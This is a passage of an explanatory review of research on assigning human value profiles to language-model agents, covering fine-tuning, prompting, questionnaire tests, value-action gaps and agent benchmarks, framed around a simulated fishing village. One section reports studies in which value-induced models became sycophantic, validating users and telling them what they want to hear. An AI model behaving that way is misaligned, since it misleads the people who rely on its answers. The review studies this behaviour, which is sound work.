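Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on new examples, which changes its weights or adds a small set of new ones. Kang, Park and colleagues (2023) were early to use it for a full profile of ten values, in *From Values to Opinions*. Their Value Injection Method trains a model on two tasks, using short arguments that people had labelled with the values each one expresses.

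For the first task, the researchers take the profile's lowest score among the values in an argument. If that score is at least 3, the model learns to say that it would make the argument, and otherwise that it would not. Ana's model would make an argument based on benevolence and security, where her lower score is 4.5, but not one based on benevolence and power, where her lower score is 2.5. In the second task, the model learns to rate how well an argument's values describe the model, using the questionnaire's six-point scale. Ana's 2.5 for power becomes a 2 in half the examples and a 3 in the other half.

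Kang and colleagues made 128 profiles from European Social Survey data and trained a separate copy of LLaMA-7B on each. They rescaled all scores to run from 0 to 1 and measured error as the average squared difference between the model's scores and the correct ones.

| Test | Value Injection Method | LLaMA-7B, profile in prompt | ChatGPT (May 2023), profile in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values questionnaire | 0.034 | 0.189 | 0.146 |
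| Everyday behaviour | 0.071 | 0.073 | 0.127 |
| Opinions on social and political issues | 0.099 | 0.137 | 0.169 |

The square roots of these errors show how far the models typically missed on the questionnaire's six-point scale. The trained models missed by a little under one point and ChatGPT by almost two, even though its prompt contained the correct scores. On the behaviour test, training a model gave almost the same result as prompting it. That test was also weaker than its name suggests, because the models only said whether they would do what a scenario described, and the researchers compared the answers with the profile instead of with anything people had done. All of these models are long out of date, and a current model would probably copy ten scores from its prompt far more accurately.

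### Moving one value and holding nine

Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, tried to change one value without changing the others. They wrote 594 statements expressing the ten values and had each model rate them from 1 to 6. To lower security, for example, they changed a model's ratings of the security statements to 1, kept its other ratings, and trained it on the edited set. They trained a control copy in the same way on the unedited ratings.

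On new statements, ratings of the targeted value fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points on average. Ratings of the other values changed by 0.2 to 0.6 points, so the training mainly affected the targeted value, at least on questionnaires.

The researchers then gave the models posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one post, somebody who has just got out of debt refuses to lend a friend a large sum. Someone who values security should side with the writer, and someone who doesn't should side with the friend. Nie and colleagues measured the shift in the model's verdicts with the formula

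gain = Σ weight × change in the verdict's probability

The weight is +1 for the verdict expected from someone who cares little about the value, −1 for the opposite verdict and +0.5 for the remaining one. Moving ten percentage points of probability from the opposite verdict to the expected one therefore counts as a 20% gain, so the percentages below look larger than the changes in probability they reflect.

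| Value lowered | Falcon3 7B | LLaMA3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 12.5 | 25.6 | 8.7 |
| Achievement | 13.7 | 19.2 | 39.6 |
| Power | −0.9 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| Security | 10.6 | 12.4 | 60.7 |
| Conformity | −3.6 | −2.4 | −3.0 |
| Benevolence | 3.5 | 9.0 | 14.0 |
| Universalism | 3.6 | 8.2 | 14.6 |
| Weighted average | 5.1 | 10.6 | 18.5 |

For five of the seven values, verdicts shifted as intended in all three models. Lowering power had a statistically reliable effect only in LLaMA. Lowering conformity failed in all three, even though the questionnaire ratings had dropped. Nie and colleagues suspected the wording, because most of the conformity statements were about following rules and holding back. When they rewrote these statements as things a person actively does, the gain became positive in all three models. Making the opposite change to the wording of the universalism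 statements turned Qwen3's gain of 14.6% into a loss of 11.8%. So a model trained on "universalism" may have learned something about the phrasing as well as the value.

Raising a value was harder than lowering it. Training a value's ratings up to 6 shifted verdicts by only 0.6% to 3.6% on average, possibly because the models already rated most values highly. Steering vectors built from the same statements had almost no effect on the verdicts. In a set of text-based games, models with a lowered achievement value scored fewer points, as expected. Lowering the power value had mixed effects, and Qwen3 scored more points.

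Fine-tuning also takes more work than prompting. Each profile needs its own trained weights, so twenty villagers with different profiles require twenty training runs. A new profile requires another run, whereas with prompting the researcher only edits a sentence.

### Programs that calculate with values

Some researchers store the values as numbers outside the model, much like the water tanks in Heidari's fishing village. The language model proposes actions and estimates their effects, and a fixed rule then uses the stored numbers to choose an action.

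Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Interest*, present a design called ASVO. It relies on social value orientation, a measure from psychology of how much weight people give to others' interests compared with their own. This covers roughly one of Schwartz's two axes, self-enhancement against self-transcendence, and leaves out openness and conservation. Each agent has eight desires, such as comfort, with levels from 0 to 10. After every action, the language model estimates the new levels for the agent itself and for the others. The program then computes

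satisfaction S = average of (current level − expected level) + δ

θ = arctan(S of others / S of self)

where δ is a constant that keeps both satisfactions positive. A larger angle θ means that the others are doing better relative to the agent. Every personality type, from altruistic to competitive, has an expected range of angles. The agent picks the action that satisfies its own desires best among those predicted to keep θ within its range.

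Suppose a prosocial villager has a range of 30° to 60° and must decide whether to share a catch. Sharing would leave the villager 1 point below its expected levels on average and a neighbour 1 point above. Keeping the fish would leave the villager 1 point above and the neighbour 3 points below. With δ = 5, sharing gives arctan(6/4) ≈ 56° and keeping gives arctan(2/6) ≈ 18°. Keeping falls outside the range, so the villager shares. Raising δ to 10 makes the same villager less generous, because keeping then gives arctan(7/11) ≈ 32°, which is allowed, and the villager keeps the fish.

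The angle also measures how satisfied everyone is, not what the agent cares about. A selfish villager with contented neighbours would have a high angle without doing anything for them. Lin and colleagues report that their agents' angles stayed within the expected ranges, but the selection rule is designed to keep them there. Language models acting as judges rated ASVO's behaviour more natural than that of rival designs (4.80 against 4.36 for the best rival in a simulated school), which is stronger evidence that the scenes are believable than that the agents follow their assigned values.

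ValuePlanner, from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Values and Behavior*, uses a weighted sum. Each agent has a fixed list of weights, and the value of a plan is

value gain = Σ over steps, Σ over values (weight of the value × change in the value)

An agent with weights of 0.7 for hedonism and 0.3 for stewardship (care for the home) might choose between playing a game, which adds 5 to hedonism, and cleaning the kitchen, which adds 8 to stewardship. Each option's score is the sum of its gains multiplied by their weights, so the game scores 3.5 and the cleaning 2.4. With the weights swapped, the game scores 1.5 and the cleaning 5.6. One copy of the language model proposes a list of goals based on this weighted sum, another criticises the list, and a conventional planning program turns the goals into physically possible actions.

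ValuePlanner's calculation made its agents better at getting what they valued, but it did not make their values easier to recognise. In ten scenarios set in a simulated home, its agents achieved a value gain of 17.1, compared with 11.9 for the best rival. When a language model guessed each agent's priorities from its behaviour, the guesses matched the assigned weights about equally well for ValuePlanner (0.80, where 1 is a perfect match) and its rivals (0.75 to 0.81).

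The home had only one occupant, so the researchers dropped power, tradition and universalism and merged benevolence with conformity. A simulation of a village would have to restore the three dropped values and separate the two merged ones. It would also need a way to check the estimated changes, because researchers can read the weights and the formula, but the numbers that go into the formula still come from a language model.

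### Why it is hard to change one value alone

An experimenter studying how valuing power affects a simulated village cannot create two groups of agents whose centred scores differ only on power, because each centred score depends on the agent's average rating. If Ana's ratings on the two power portraits rise by 3 points each, her average over all 21 portraits rises by 6/21, or about 0.29. Her centred score for benevolence then falls from +1.5 to about +1.21, even though her ratings on the benevolence portraits haven't changed. Schwartz's theory predicts further changes, because people who care more about power tend to care less about benevolence, and a faithful agent should reproduce that pattern.

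Other changes are unrelated to the theory. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, used prompting, training, and both together to give models fifteen values that are common in conversation, such as empathy, honesty and creativity. They tested eight versions of OLMo-2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral-nemo, and counted how often each value appeared in replies to 6,360 requests about political issues.

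Models already trained to follow instructions responded much more to prompts than to further training. In the instruction-tuned version of OLMo-2, the assigned value appeared in 3% of replies with no intervention, 4% after further training, 54% with a prompt and 56% with both. Training alone had a large effect only on models that had not been instruction-tuned.

Models given one value also expressed related ones, such as fairness when given justice and innovation when given creativity. Sometimes models expressed the opposite of the assigned value. Instruction-tuned models given deception most often expressed transparency and accountability, probably because of their earlier safety training. Models given empathy, honesty or respect for the law refused more harmful requests. Assigning creativity reduced refusals, and did so more than assigning violence or deception.

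Models given any of the fifteen values became more empathetic and more inclined to validate the user. Arora and colleagues regard this as a rise in sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. They compared models that had received both the prompt and the training with models that had received neither, so some of the rise may come from the procedure rather than the values.

Sycophancy could easily mislead an experimenter in the fishing village. Suppose agents trained for benevolence vote for a quota and untrained agents vote against it. Benevolence might explain the difference, or the trained agents might have agreed with whichever neighbour spoke first. Nie and colleagues' control copy, which went through the same training with no value changed, helps separate the two explanations. The experimenter could also measure all ten values after the training and repeat the experiment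 with a proposal that benevolent people ought to reject.

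## Do the agents answer questions like people who hold those values?

When a prompt names only one value, the backbone model has to fill in the other nine. Two research groups have used values questionnaires to test whether models fill them in as people would, for example by giving a low benevolence score to someone who prizes power.

### Drawing a map of the answers

Rozen and colleagues and Yehudai and colleagues both compare agents with people in four steps:

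1. They score every completed questionnaire, which gives one number per value.
2. For each pair of values, they calculate the correlation across all the questionnaires. It is 1 if the two scores rise and fall in perfect step, −1 if one falls exactly as the other rises, and 0 if there is no such relation.
3. They place the values on a flat map, with positively correlated values close together and negatively correlated ones far apart (multidimensional scaling). Human answers give a rough circle, in the order that Schwartz's theory predicts.
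4. They shift, rotate and resize the agents' map until it lies as close as possible to the human one (Procrustes analysis), and measure the mismatch that remains.

Rozen and colleagues used the 57-portrait questionnaire, which covers 19 narrower values. Their map of human values came from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. They tested GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, all now several generations old. Each model filled in the questionnaire 300 times with each of five prompts, at two randomness settings.

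| Prompt | What it adds to the instructions | Mismatch with the human map (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Nothing | 0.42 to 0.92 |
| Name | A title and surname | 0.12 to 0.71 |
| Demographic | Age, gender, occupation and hobby | 0.15 to 0.75 |
| Persona | A short description of an invented person, written by the model | 0.22 to 0.58 |
| Value Anchor | One thing the person cares about, such as protecting the environment | 0.10 to 0.23 |

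Only the Value Anchor prompt gave a good match for every model. The average ranking of the values was easier to reproduce, and many combinations of model and prompt came close to the human order. But GPT-4 with the basic prompt ranked obeying rules first, compared with 16th among people, and caring for close others 18th, compared with first among people.

Rozen and colleagues also looked at why anchoring works. In five of the six models, scores fell smoothly from the anchored value towards the opposite side of the circle, roughly along a sine curve. A circular map then follows almost automatically. Suppose value j lies at angle θⱼ on the circle, and an agent anchored at angle a gives it a score of cos(θⱼ − a). If the agents' anchors are spread evenly around the circle, then

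correlation between values j and k = cos(θⱼ − θₖ)

With ten evenly spaced values, neighbours correlate at 0.81 and opposites at −1. The map therefore mainly tests whether a model places the values in the right order around the circle, and is a much weaker test of whether any one agent has a realistic profile. The agents in this example follow the theory perfectly, which no real population does. Because step 4 resizes the map, values that conflict far too strongly can still fit well.

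### Seven models and five populations

Yehudai and colleagues asked seven models, dating from 2022 to 2025, more than five million questions. They used the 40-portrait questionnaire and ran each of their ten value prompts 100 times. Prompts that named the value without defining it produced a less consistent pattern.

To build a population, the researchers had to decide how many agents should receive each prompt, and how to represent the people without a single dominant value (up to 53%). They compared five mixtures, three of them based on how common each dominant value is among people:

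- **Equal:** each of the ten prompts makes up 10% of the population.
- **Dominant only:** the mixture leaves out the 53% and scales up the human shares of the ten values to fill the gap.
- **Spread:** the human shares stay as they are, and the 53% are divided equally among the ten prompts.
- **Unprompted:** the human shares stay as they are, and the 53% receive no value prompt.
- **By fit:** prompts that gave more human-like correlations count for more.

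The score is 100 × (1 − d), where d is the mismatch left after step 4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Equal | Dominant only | Spread | Unprompted | By fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XXL | 78.2 | 75.5 | 78.5 | 79.5 | 75.1 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 83.6 | 88.4 | 87.3 | 87.4 | 86.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 79.5 | 80.9 | 82.3 | 82.5 | 79.1 |
| Llama-3-70B | 84.4 | 85.8 | 86.6 | 88.4 | 86.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 73.6 | 75.2 | 75.7 | 76.8 | 71.1 |
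| GPT-OSS-120B | 75.7 | 79.0 | 78.7 | 80.3 | 72.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 80.8 | 81.5 | 83.2 | 84.8 | 80.9 |
| Average | 79.4 | 80.9 | 81.8 | 82.8 | 78.8 |

Leaving 53% of the agents unprompted gave the best score for every model except Mixtral. Yehudai and colleagues conclude that an unprompted model is the best stand-in for a person without a dominant value. Leaving some agents unprompted probably helps because each value prompt creates an extreme case, and a human population isn't made up entirely of extreme cases. The gain over the "spread" mixture is only one point, though. Using unprompted agents also has a drawback for anyone building a village, because they all share the model's default profile and differ only by chance.

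### From values to reported behaviour

Yehudai and colleagues then gave the agents five questionnaires about behaviour and personality. They correlated each value with each behaviour, which produced a table of numbers, and took the corresponding table from published human studies. The score is the correlation between the two tables, multiplied by 100. These are the results for the mixture with 53% unprompted:

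| Questionnaire | Human comparison | Average score | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity game: keep 15 shekels, or give them to a partner and trigger an equal donation | 46 Israeli students | 77.7 | 59 to 88 |
| Frequency of 85 everyday behaviours | About 2,000 adults and students in four countries | 72.5 | 60 to 79 |
| Big Five personality traits | 246 Israeli students | 64.4 | 55 to 71 |
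| Likelihood of donating to nine kinds of cause | 1,318 Australian and American donors | 45.2 | 37 to 50 |
| Helping and sharing | 585 young Italian adults | 39.1 | −4 to 60 |

The average scores over the five questionnaires were 45.8 for Llama-3-8B, 51.5 for Mixtral, 61.2 for Flan-T5-XXL, 62.8 for Llama-3-70B, 63.8 for GPT-OSS-20B, 65.3 for GPT-OSS-120B and 68.0 for Qwen3-235B. On these tests, the equal mixture did slightly better than the unprompted one for all seven models, so the best way to compose a population depends on what the researcher measures.

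The agents did very little in these tests that would count as behaviour. The everyday questionnaire asks how often respondents did certain things in the past year, but the agents had no past actions to report. Most of the human data are also self-reports, so the high score mainly shows that two sets of questionnaire answers agree. In the charity game, the agents had no money to lose. The human results for that game are also imprecise, because with only 46 students each correlation has a margin of error of roughly ±0.3. The everyday questionnaire has a larger sample and covers more behaviours, so it gives firmer evidence that the value prompts shift answers in human-like directions.

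All of these scores come from prompts that name one value. Yehudai and colleagues also tried giving the models a questionnaire that another value-prompted model had filled in. The average score fell from 59.0 to 41.5. GPT-OSS-120B did well with the questionnaire alone (67.6), but Qwen3-235B did not (16.8). A researcher who wants to give Ana's full profile to a villager can't assume that success with one-sentence prompts will carry over.

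### Have the models already seen the test?

Schwartz's theory and questionnaires appear throughout the academic literature, so models may have learned the expected answers in training. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on four questionnaires. One was the 40-portrait questionnaire that Yehudai and colleagues used. When the researchers hid the key word of a portrait, the models supplied it 57% of the time on average. The models scored 0.91 out of 1 at naming the value a portrait measures. When told to aim for a particular score, they missed by 0.35 points on average, compared with 2.17 for random answers. But when asked to write out a portrait from its number alone, they produced text no closer to the original than a general definition of the value.

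These results are better evidence of familiarity than of memorisation. A portrait of somebody who wants to be rich obviously measures power, so a careful reader could hit a target score without having seen the questionnaire before. The problem is harder if a model has learned the theory itself, because it could then reproduce the opposition between power and benevolence on any questionnaire, even a new one, without that opposition affecting how it would divide a catch of fish.

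In *Beyond words*, Chulvi, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o on a scale it could not have seen before. They added two new needs, excitement and transcendence (connection to something larger than oneself), to an established scale of psychological needs. *Beyond Words*, a summary of the study by the AI company Symanto, describes 7,290 personas that combined gender, life stage, education, income, cultural background and personality traits. GPT-4o's answers grouped correctly under both the old and new needs. The model is therefore unlikely to have been recalling a particular scale, although the ideas behind the new items were hardly new to it.

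The same personas did less well on Schwartz's values. According to Symanto, they reproduced seven of nine compatibilities between values but only seven of twelve conflicts. Women and non-binary personas leaned disproportionately towards universalism and benevolence, which Chulvi and colleagues regard as benevolent sexism. Cultural background made almost no difference. The persona descriptions didn't specify values, so GPT-4o had to infer them. In *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, Barrie and Cerina (2026) found a related problem when they gave 28 models demographic personas and compared their answers to 52 attitude questions with the 2024 General Social Survey.

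### Building personas from real people's values

If descriptions of a person's background bring in stereotypes, researchers can start from values that real people have reported. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) did this for ten countries with data from the World Values Survey. It used the ten items behind the survey's cultural map, not Schwartz's values. A language model turned each possible answer into a sentence beginning with "You", and each persona combined the sentences that matched one respondent's answers. The wording had to prevent unwanted inferences, so that a sentence about opposing homosexuality, for example, would not make the persona conservative about everything. Without this precaution, the predictions got worse.

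Twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, then answered 35 other questions from the survey. The researchers measured the gap between the simulated and real national averages as a percentage of the answer scale. The gap was 16.4% when models answered as a typical human, 15.4% when they answered as a typical person from the country, 13.8% with demographic personas and 10.8% with value personas, which is still about one point on a ten-point scale. Compared with the country prompt, value personas reduced the gap from 17.4% to 12.1% for Ghana and from 11.7% to 8.6% for the United Kingdom.

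The answers also varied much less than those of real respondents. Abels and colleagues corrected this afterwards by adjusting the probability pₖ that a model gives to each answer rₖ:

new probability ∝ pₖ^(1/T) × exp(β × rₖ)

Setting T above 1 spreads the answers out, and β then restores the original average. For example, if a model gives the answers 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 4%, 64% and 32%, setting T to 2 and applying β changes them to about 11%, 50% and 39%, which keeps the average at 2.28. The researchers chose T for each question using human answers to the other questions, and the adjusted spread came close to the spread of human answers.

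The correction works on numbered answers and needs human data to set T. A researcher could correct the villagers' daily catches in the same way, given records of how much real fishers' catches vary. The correction doesn't work on the villagers' conversations, because they have no scale to adjust, and those conversations may reduce variety further.

### The right pattern at the wrong strength

National averages can be roughly right even when individual agents are poor copies of the people they are based on. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) compared each agent with its own human counterpart. For 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, they gave GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash the person's country, circumstances and 21 answers about values. The models then answered 15 other questions that the person had also answered, on subjects such as trust,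 immigration and climate change.

Values influenced the models' answers far more than they influenced people's. They accounted for about 7% of the variation in the human answers. In the models' answers, the variation due to values equaled 31% of the total human variation for Gemini and 35% for GPT-5-mini, four to five times the human figure. Both models relied heavily on whichever value was closest in meaning to the question. When GPT-5-mini answered a question about personal responsibility for climate change, the rating for caring about nature accounted for 62% of the predictable variation. Among people, that rating accounted for 25%, less than country did.

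The models' average answers were wrong too, typically by 0.44 standard deviations for Gemini and 0.50 for GPT-5-mini. A fifth of the human respondents had no interest in politics at all, compared with about one in a thousand simulated ones. The models' answers correlated with the matching person's at only 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. A conventional regression fitted to the human data reached 0.44 with the same information. Asking GPT-5-mini the same questions again restored little of the missing individual variation.

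The study's design may explain some of this. Both models are fairly small, and the prompt called each persona a consumer and listed the values immediately before the question, which could have increased the values' influence. But the result agrees with what Abels and colleagues found about spread, and it applies to the kind of prompt that would give a villager a real person's profile.

A test based on correlations can miss such errors. Suppose that in a real village ten benevolent fishers each take one fish a day and ten power-minded fishers each take three. The total is 40, which the lake in the harsh setting can replace. In the simulated village, the benevolent agents each take three and the power-minded ones each take five. The correlation between power and catch is the same, but the total is 80 and the lake empties.

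Suchecki and Florès consider simulated respondents suitable for exploring the direction of an effect, trying out questionnaires and comparing broad groups. The other studies support a similar use. A researcher could reasonably use simulated villagers prompted with values to predict that people who prize power will like a fishing quota less than people who prize benevolence. To predict whether the quota would win a vote, the researcher would still have to ask people, because the result depends on how many in each group would oppose it.

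## Do the agents act on the values they are given?

The state of the lake depends on how many fish the agents take, not on their questionnaire answers. But agents that always acted on their top value would imitate people poorly, because people's values only loosely predict their behaviour.

### How far people act on their values

Bardi and Schwartz (2003), in *Values and Behavior*, compared people's values with common behaviours that express them. Stimulation and tradition related strongly to behaviour. Hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction related moderately, and security, conformity, achievement and benevolence only marginally. Bardi and Schwartz suggest that social pressure explains the difference. Nearly everyone helps a friend who is moving house, for example, so helping is weak evidence that someone values benevolence. Skydiving is optional, so people who do it probably value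 stimulation.

Other research fits this account. *Explorations in Reported Moral Behaviors, Values, and Moral Emotions in Four Countries* notes that values predict behaviour better when the value is relatively unimportant to most people or the behaviour is rare. It also cites a study in which values were much more strongly linked to empathy among men than among women, whose gender role already includes empathy.

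A single action is weak evidence of a person's values. *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* (Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes a value trait, what matters to a person in general, from a value state, what matters to them at a particular moment. Someone with a strong benevolence trait is quicker to notice when others need help, but doesn't act benevolently all day. The researchers asked 374 people seven times a day for a week what they had just been doing and how important nine values were to them while doing it. Values were meaningfully linked to behavior in the 9,416 activities reported, and in a separate survey of 703 people about the past year.

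Skimina and colleagues also discuss behaviours that express opposite values in different people. One villager may fish late into the night to get rich, and another to feed a sick neighbour. Across the village, fishing late might then correlate with neither power nor benevolence, even though values motivated both villagers.

A faithful copy of Ana, who values benevolence well above power, should therefore take somewhat fewer fish over many days than a villager who prizes power, with plenty of exceptions. A copy that never took an extra fish would be more consistent than most benevolent people.

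### Two different tests

Researchers can compare the values they assign to an agent, the values it states, and the actions it chooses. Suppose a researcher assigns a villager agent a strong desire for power, but the agent says it cares little for power and takes only two fish a day. Its stated values match its actions, so it has no value–action gap, even though it has ignored its assigned values.

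Studies of the value–action gap mostly compare a model's statements about its values with its actions, which shows whether a researcher can trust those statements. Fewer studies compare actions with the assigned profile, which is necessary to measure value faithfulness.

### ValueActionLens: stated values and chosen actions

*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) introduces a test called ValueActionLens. The test combines twelve countries with eleven topics to make 132 scenarios, such as health in Nigeria, and pairs each with 56 narrow values from Schwartz's research, such as loyalty and social power. For each pairing, a language model wrote one action that serves the value and one that goes against it, for a total of 14,784 actions. In separate tasks, the tested models rated how far they agreed with the value in that setting and chose between the two actions. The prompts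 named a country but assigned no values.

The main measure is an F1 score, which here focuses on the values a model rejects. Let B be the number of cases in which the model both rejects the value and chooses the action against it, and let M be the number of mismatches between statement and action. Then

F1 = 2B / (2B + M)

Suppose two models each have 16 mismatches in 100 cases. If B is 10 for the first model, its F1 is 20/36, or 0.56. If B is 2 for the second, its F1 is 4/20, or 0.20. Words and actions match in 84 cases for both models, but the second model's score is almost two-thirds lower because it rejects values less often.

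| Model | F1 | Mismatches | Accepted the value, acted against it | Rejected the value, acted for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.56 | 15.5% | 415 | 729 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B distilled version) | 0.51 | 16.3% | 789 | 413 |
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 14.2% | 626 | 427 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.46 | 16.1% | 497 | 695 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.43 | 14.7% | 802 | 284 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.41 | 15.0% | 903 | 203 |
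| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.18 | 19.2% | 36 | 1,385 |

The F1 scores differ by a factor of three, while the share of mismatches ranges only from 14% to 19%. GPT-4o-mini has the best F1 score but ranks fourth on mismatches. Still, GPT-3.5-turbo's low F1 score reflects an unusual pattern in which nearly all its mismatches came from rejecting a value and then choosing the action that served it.

In a case about work in India, a model disagreed with social power as a value, then chose to make decisions for its team and hold everyone to its own deadlines. In another, about religious life in America, a model endorsed loyalty but chose to criticise members of its own congregation in public. Neither choice clearly contradicts what the model said, since somebody has to set a team's deadlines and a loyal member might criticise a congregation to improve it.

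Shen and colleagues had people from nine of the countries check 90 of the actions, and the checkers judged that 88% correctly expressed agreement or disagreement with the value. If about one action in eight is mislabelled, those errors could account for a good part of a mismatch rate of 14% to 19%. The models are also old now, so the study's method is more useful than its ranking.

### VALDI: does thinking first help?

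*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) tested whether models behave more consistently when they reason before answering. It used VALDI, a set of 4,941 situations in which someone asks for advice. For each situation, the model rated whether its advice should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of Schwartz's ten values. It then wrote one reply straight away and another after four steps of written reasoning.

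Two further models acted as the judge. One found the values in each reply and the other decided whether the reply encouraged or discouraged them. The score averages separate F1 scores for encouraging, discouraging and neutral treatment. Random labels would score about 0.30. These are the results on the same 500 situations:

| Model | Immediate reply | Reply after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 |
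| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.442 | 0.399 |

Reasoning lowered the score for three models and raised it slightly for Gemini. Stimulation, power and achievement often appeared in GPT-4o's reasoning but not in its reply, while security and universalism were more likely to carry over to the reply.

The scores probably overstate the inconsistency, because a value that a reply leaves out counts as neutral. A reply that should encourage seven values but mentions only three gets four wrong, even if it advises against none of them. Short advice can hardly promote seven values at once, especially when some conflict.

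Rakshit and colleagues then tried to correct the replies. A program compared the values in GPT-4o's reply with those the model had endorsed, wrote instructions for fixing the differences, and had the reply rewritten. Two rounds of this raised the score from 0.451 to 0.577. Revising only the reasoning and then generating a new reply from it raised the score only slightly, from 0.432 to 0.444.

The same judging method guided the repairs and scored the results, so some of the gain may come from tailoring the repairs to that method. A blind comparison by people is better evidence. Excluding ties, they thought the rewritten reply matched the stated values better than the original in 65% to 68% of cases, and in 57% to 60% when only the reasoning had changed.

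An experimenter could add a similar check to the fishing village, comparing each proposed catch with the villager's assigned profile before allowing it. This might make the villagers follow their profiles more closely. The check would also determine how many fish a benevolent person takes, so the experimenter would need evidence that its standard is right.

### Does a persona make a model more consistent?

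Two bachelor's theses submitted at Delft University of Technology in June 2026 gave models a persona and again compared their statements with their actions. Each used 616 dilemmas, one for each combination of 56 values and 11 topics. The models had six possible actions instead of two, ranging from strongly for the value to strongly against it.

In *Exploring the value-action gap*, Lakerveld (2026) wrote twelve personas from ten variables used to make the World Values Survey's cultural map, such as religiosity and trust in other people. Four personas were moderate, four were extreme, and four were incongruous, meaning they combined views from opposite ends of the map. An incongruous persona might, for example, believe in God and support abortion, or distrust most people and be active in politics. The table gives the average distance between stated value and chosen action on a scale from 0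 to 2, where lower is more consistent.

| Model | No persona | Moderate | Extreme | Incongruous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.59 |

The moderate personas look best partly because the measure is the distance between a persona's agreement with a value and its chosen action. If the six answers are evenly spaced from −1 to 1, a persona that strongly agrees with a value (1) and picks a mildly supportive action (0.2) has a distance of 0.8, even though both answers support the value. The distance is only 0.4 for a persona that contradicts itself by mildly agreeing (0.2) and then picking a mildly opposed action (−0.2). Moderate personas did not improve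 the F1 score, which depends only on direction, but extreme ones did, for example raising it from 0.69 to 0.80 for Qwen3.6 27B.

The incongruous personas had the largest distances of the three kinds in every model, and two models did worse with them than with no persona. Lakerveld cites earlier research in which models turned such personas into stereotypes of the group they seemed to belong to. This matters for simulations because many real people hold views that don't usually go together. A model might play Mara, who rates both benevolence and power highly, as an ordinary altruist or an ordinary power-seeker.

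*Evaluating the Value-Action Gap in Small Language Models using Moral Foundations Theory* (Lekkerkerker, 2026) used a psychological theory that divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. It assigned models 64 profiles, one for each combination of high and low settings. The profiles brought the models' statements and actions closer together in 41 of 64 cases for Llama 3.2 1B, 39 for Qwen 2.5 3B and one for Gemma 2 2B. These models are tiny and were already dated in 2026, so their failures are weak evidence about larger models.

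The thesis gives an example of how F1 can mislead. Qwen contradicted itself in 72% of cases and Gemma in 13%, yet Qwen had the higher F1 score (0.30 against 0.11). About half of Qwen's answers rejected the value, compared with about 7% of Gemma's.

Neither thesis establishes value faithfulness. Lakerveld's personas have views on religion and trust but no assigned score for traits such as politeness, so their polite or impolite actions can't be checked against one. The results show whether a persona makes a model more consistent with itself, which is useful but different from value faithfulness.

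### Agent-ValueBench: values in working agents

All the tests so far ask a model to choose or write one answer. Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-ValueBench*, instead gave agents jobs to carry out with software tools, in 394 simulated environments. Each of the 4,335 tasks puts two values in conflict without naming them. A judge model scores the whole sequence of actions against a list of observable behaviours, with 0, 1 or 2 points for each. Psychologists checked the tasks and the lists. The score for a value is

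score = R × Σ(weight × points) / (2 × Σ weight)

where R sets the top of the scale.

Suppose an agent manages a village's fishing permits, and the task sets benevolence against power. Three behaviours express benevolence, with weights of 2, 1 and 1, and the agent earns 2, 1 and 0 points. With R = 10, its benevolence score is 10 × 5/8 = 6.25. If its power score is 2.5, benevolence wins this task. A Bradley–Terry model, a method also used to rank chess players, turns many such wins and losses into a strength θ for each value:

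probability that value v beats value u = θᵥ / (θᵥ + θᵤ)

If benevolence has a strength of 3 and power a strength of 1, benevolence should win 75% of their contests.

Dong and colleagues gave four models, including GPT-5.4, the same items as multiple-choice questions and as tasks, and the models showed different value priorities in the two formats. Some of the difference may come from the scoring, since multiple-choice answers, unlike task responses, need no judge. But the result is a strong reason not to infer a villager's conduct from a questionnaire, even when the backbone model is the same.

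The harness, the program that supplies the model's tools and manages the agent's steps, also affected the agents' values. Moving Claude Sonnet 4.6 from a simple harness to OpenClaw raised conformity from seventh to second among Schwartz's ten values. The same harness could raise a value in one model and lower it in another. A researcher who changes how villagers store memories or send messages may therefore change their values too, and should measure those values again.

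With no values assigned, the fourteen models in the study had broadly similar priorities. Of Schwartz's values, security, self-direction and universalism scored highest on average, and benevolence was among the lowest. People usually put benevolence first, so an agent with no assigned values is a questionable stand-in for an average villager when it is doing tasks.

### Assigned priorities in action

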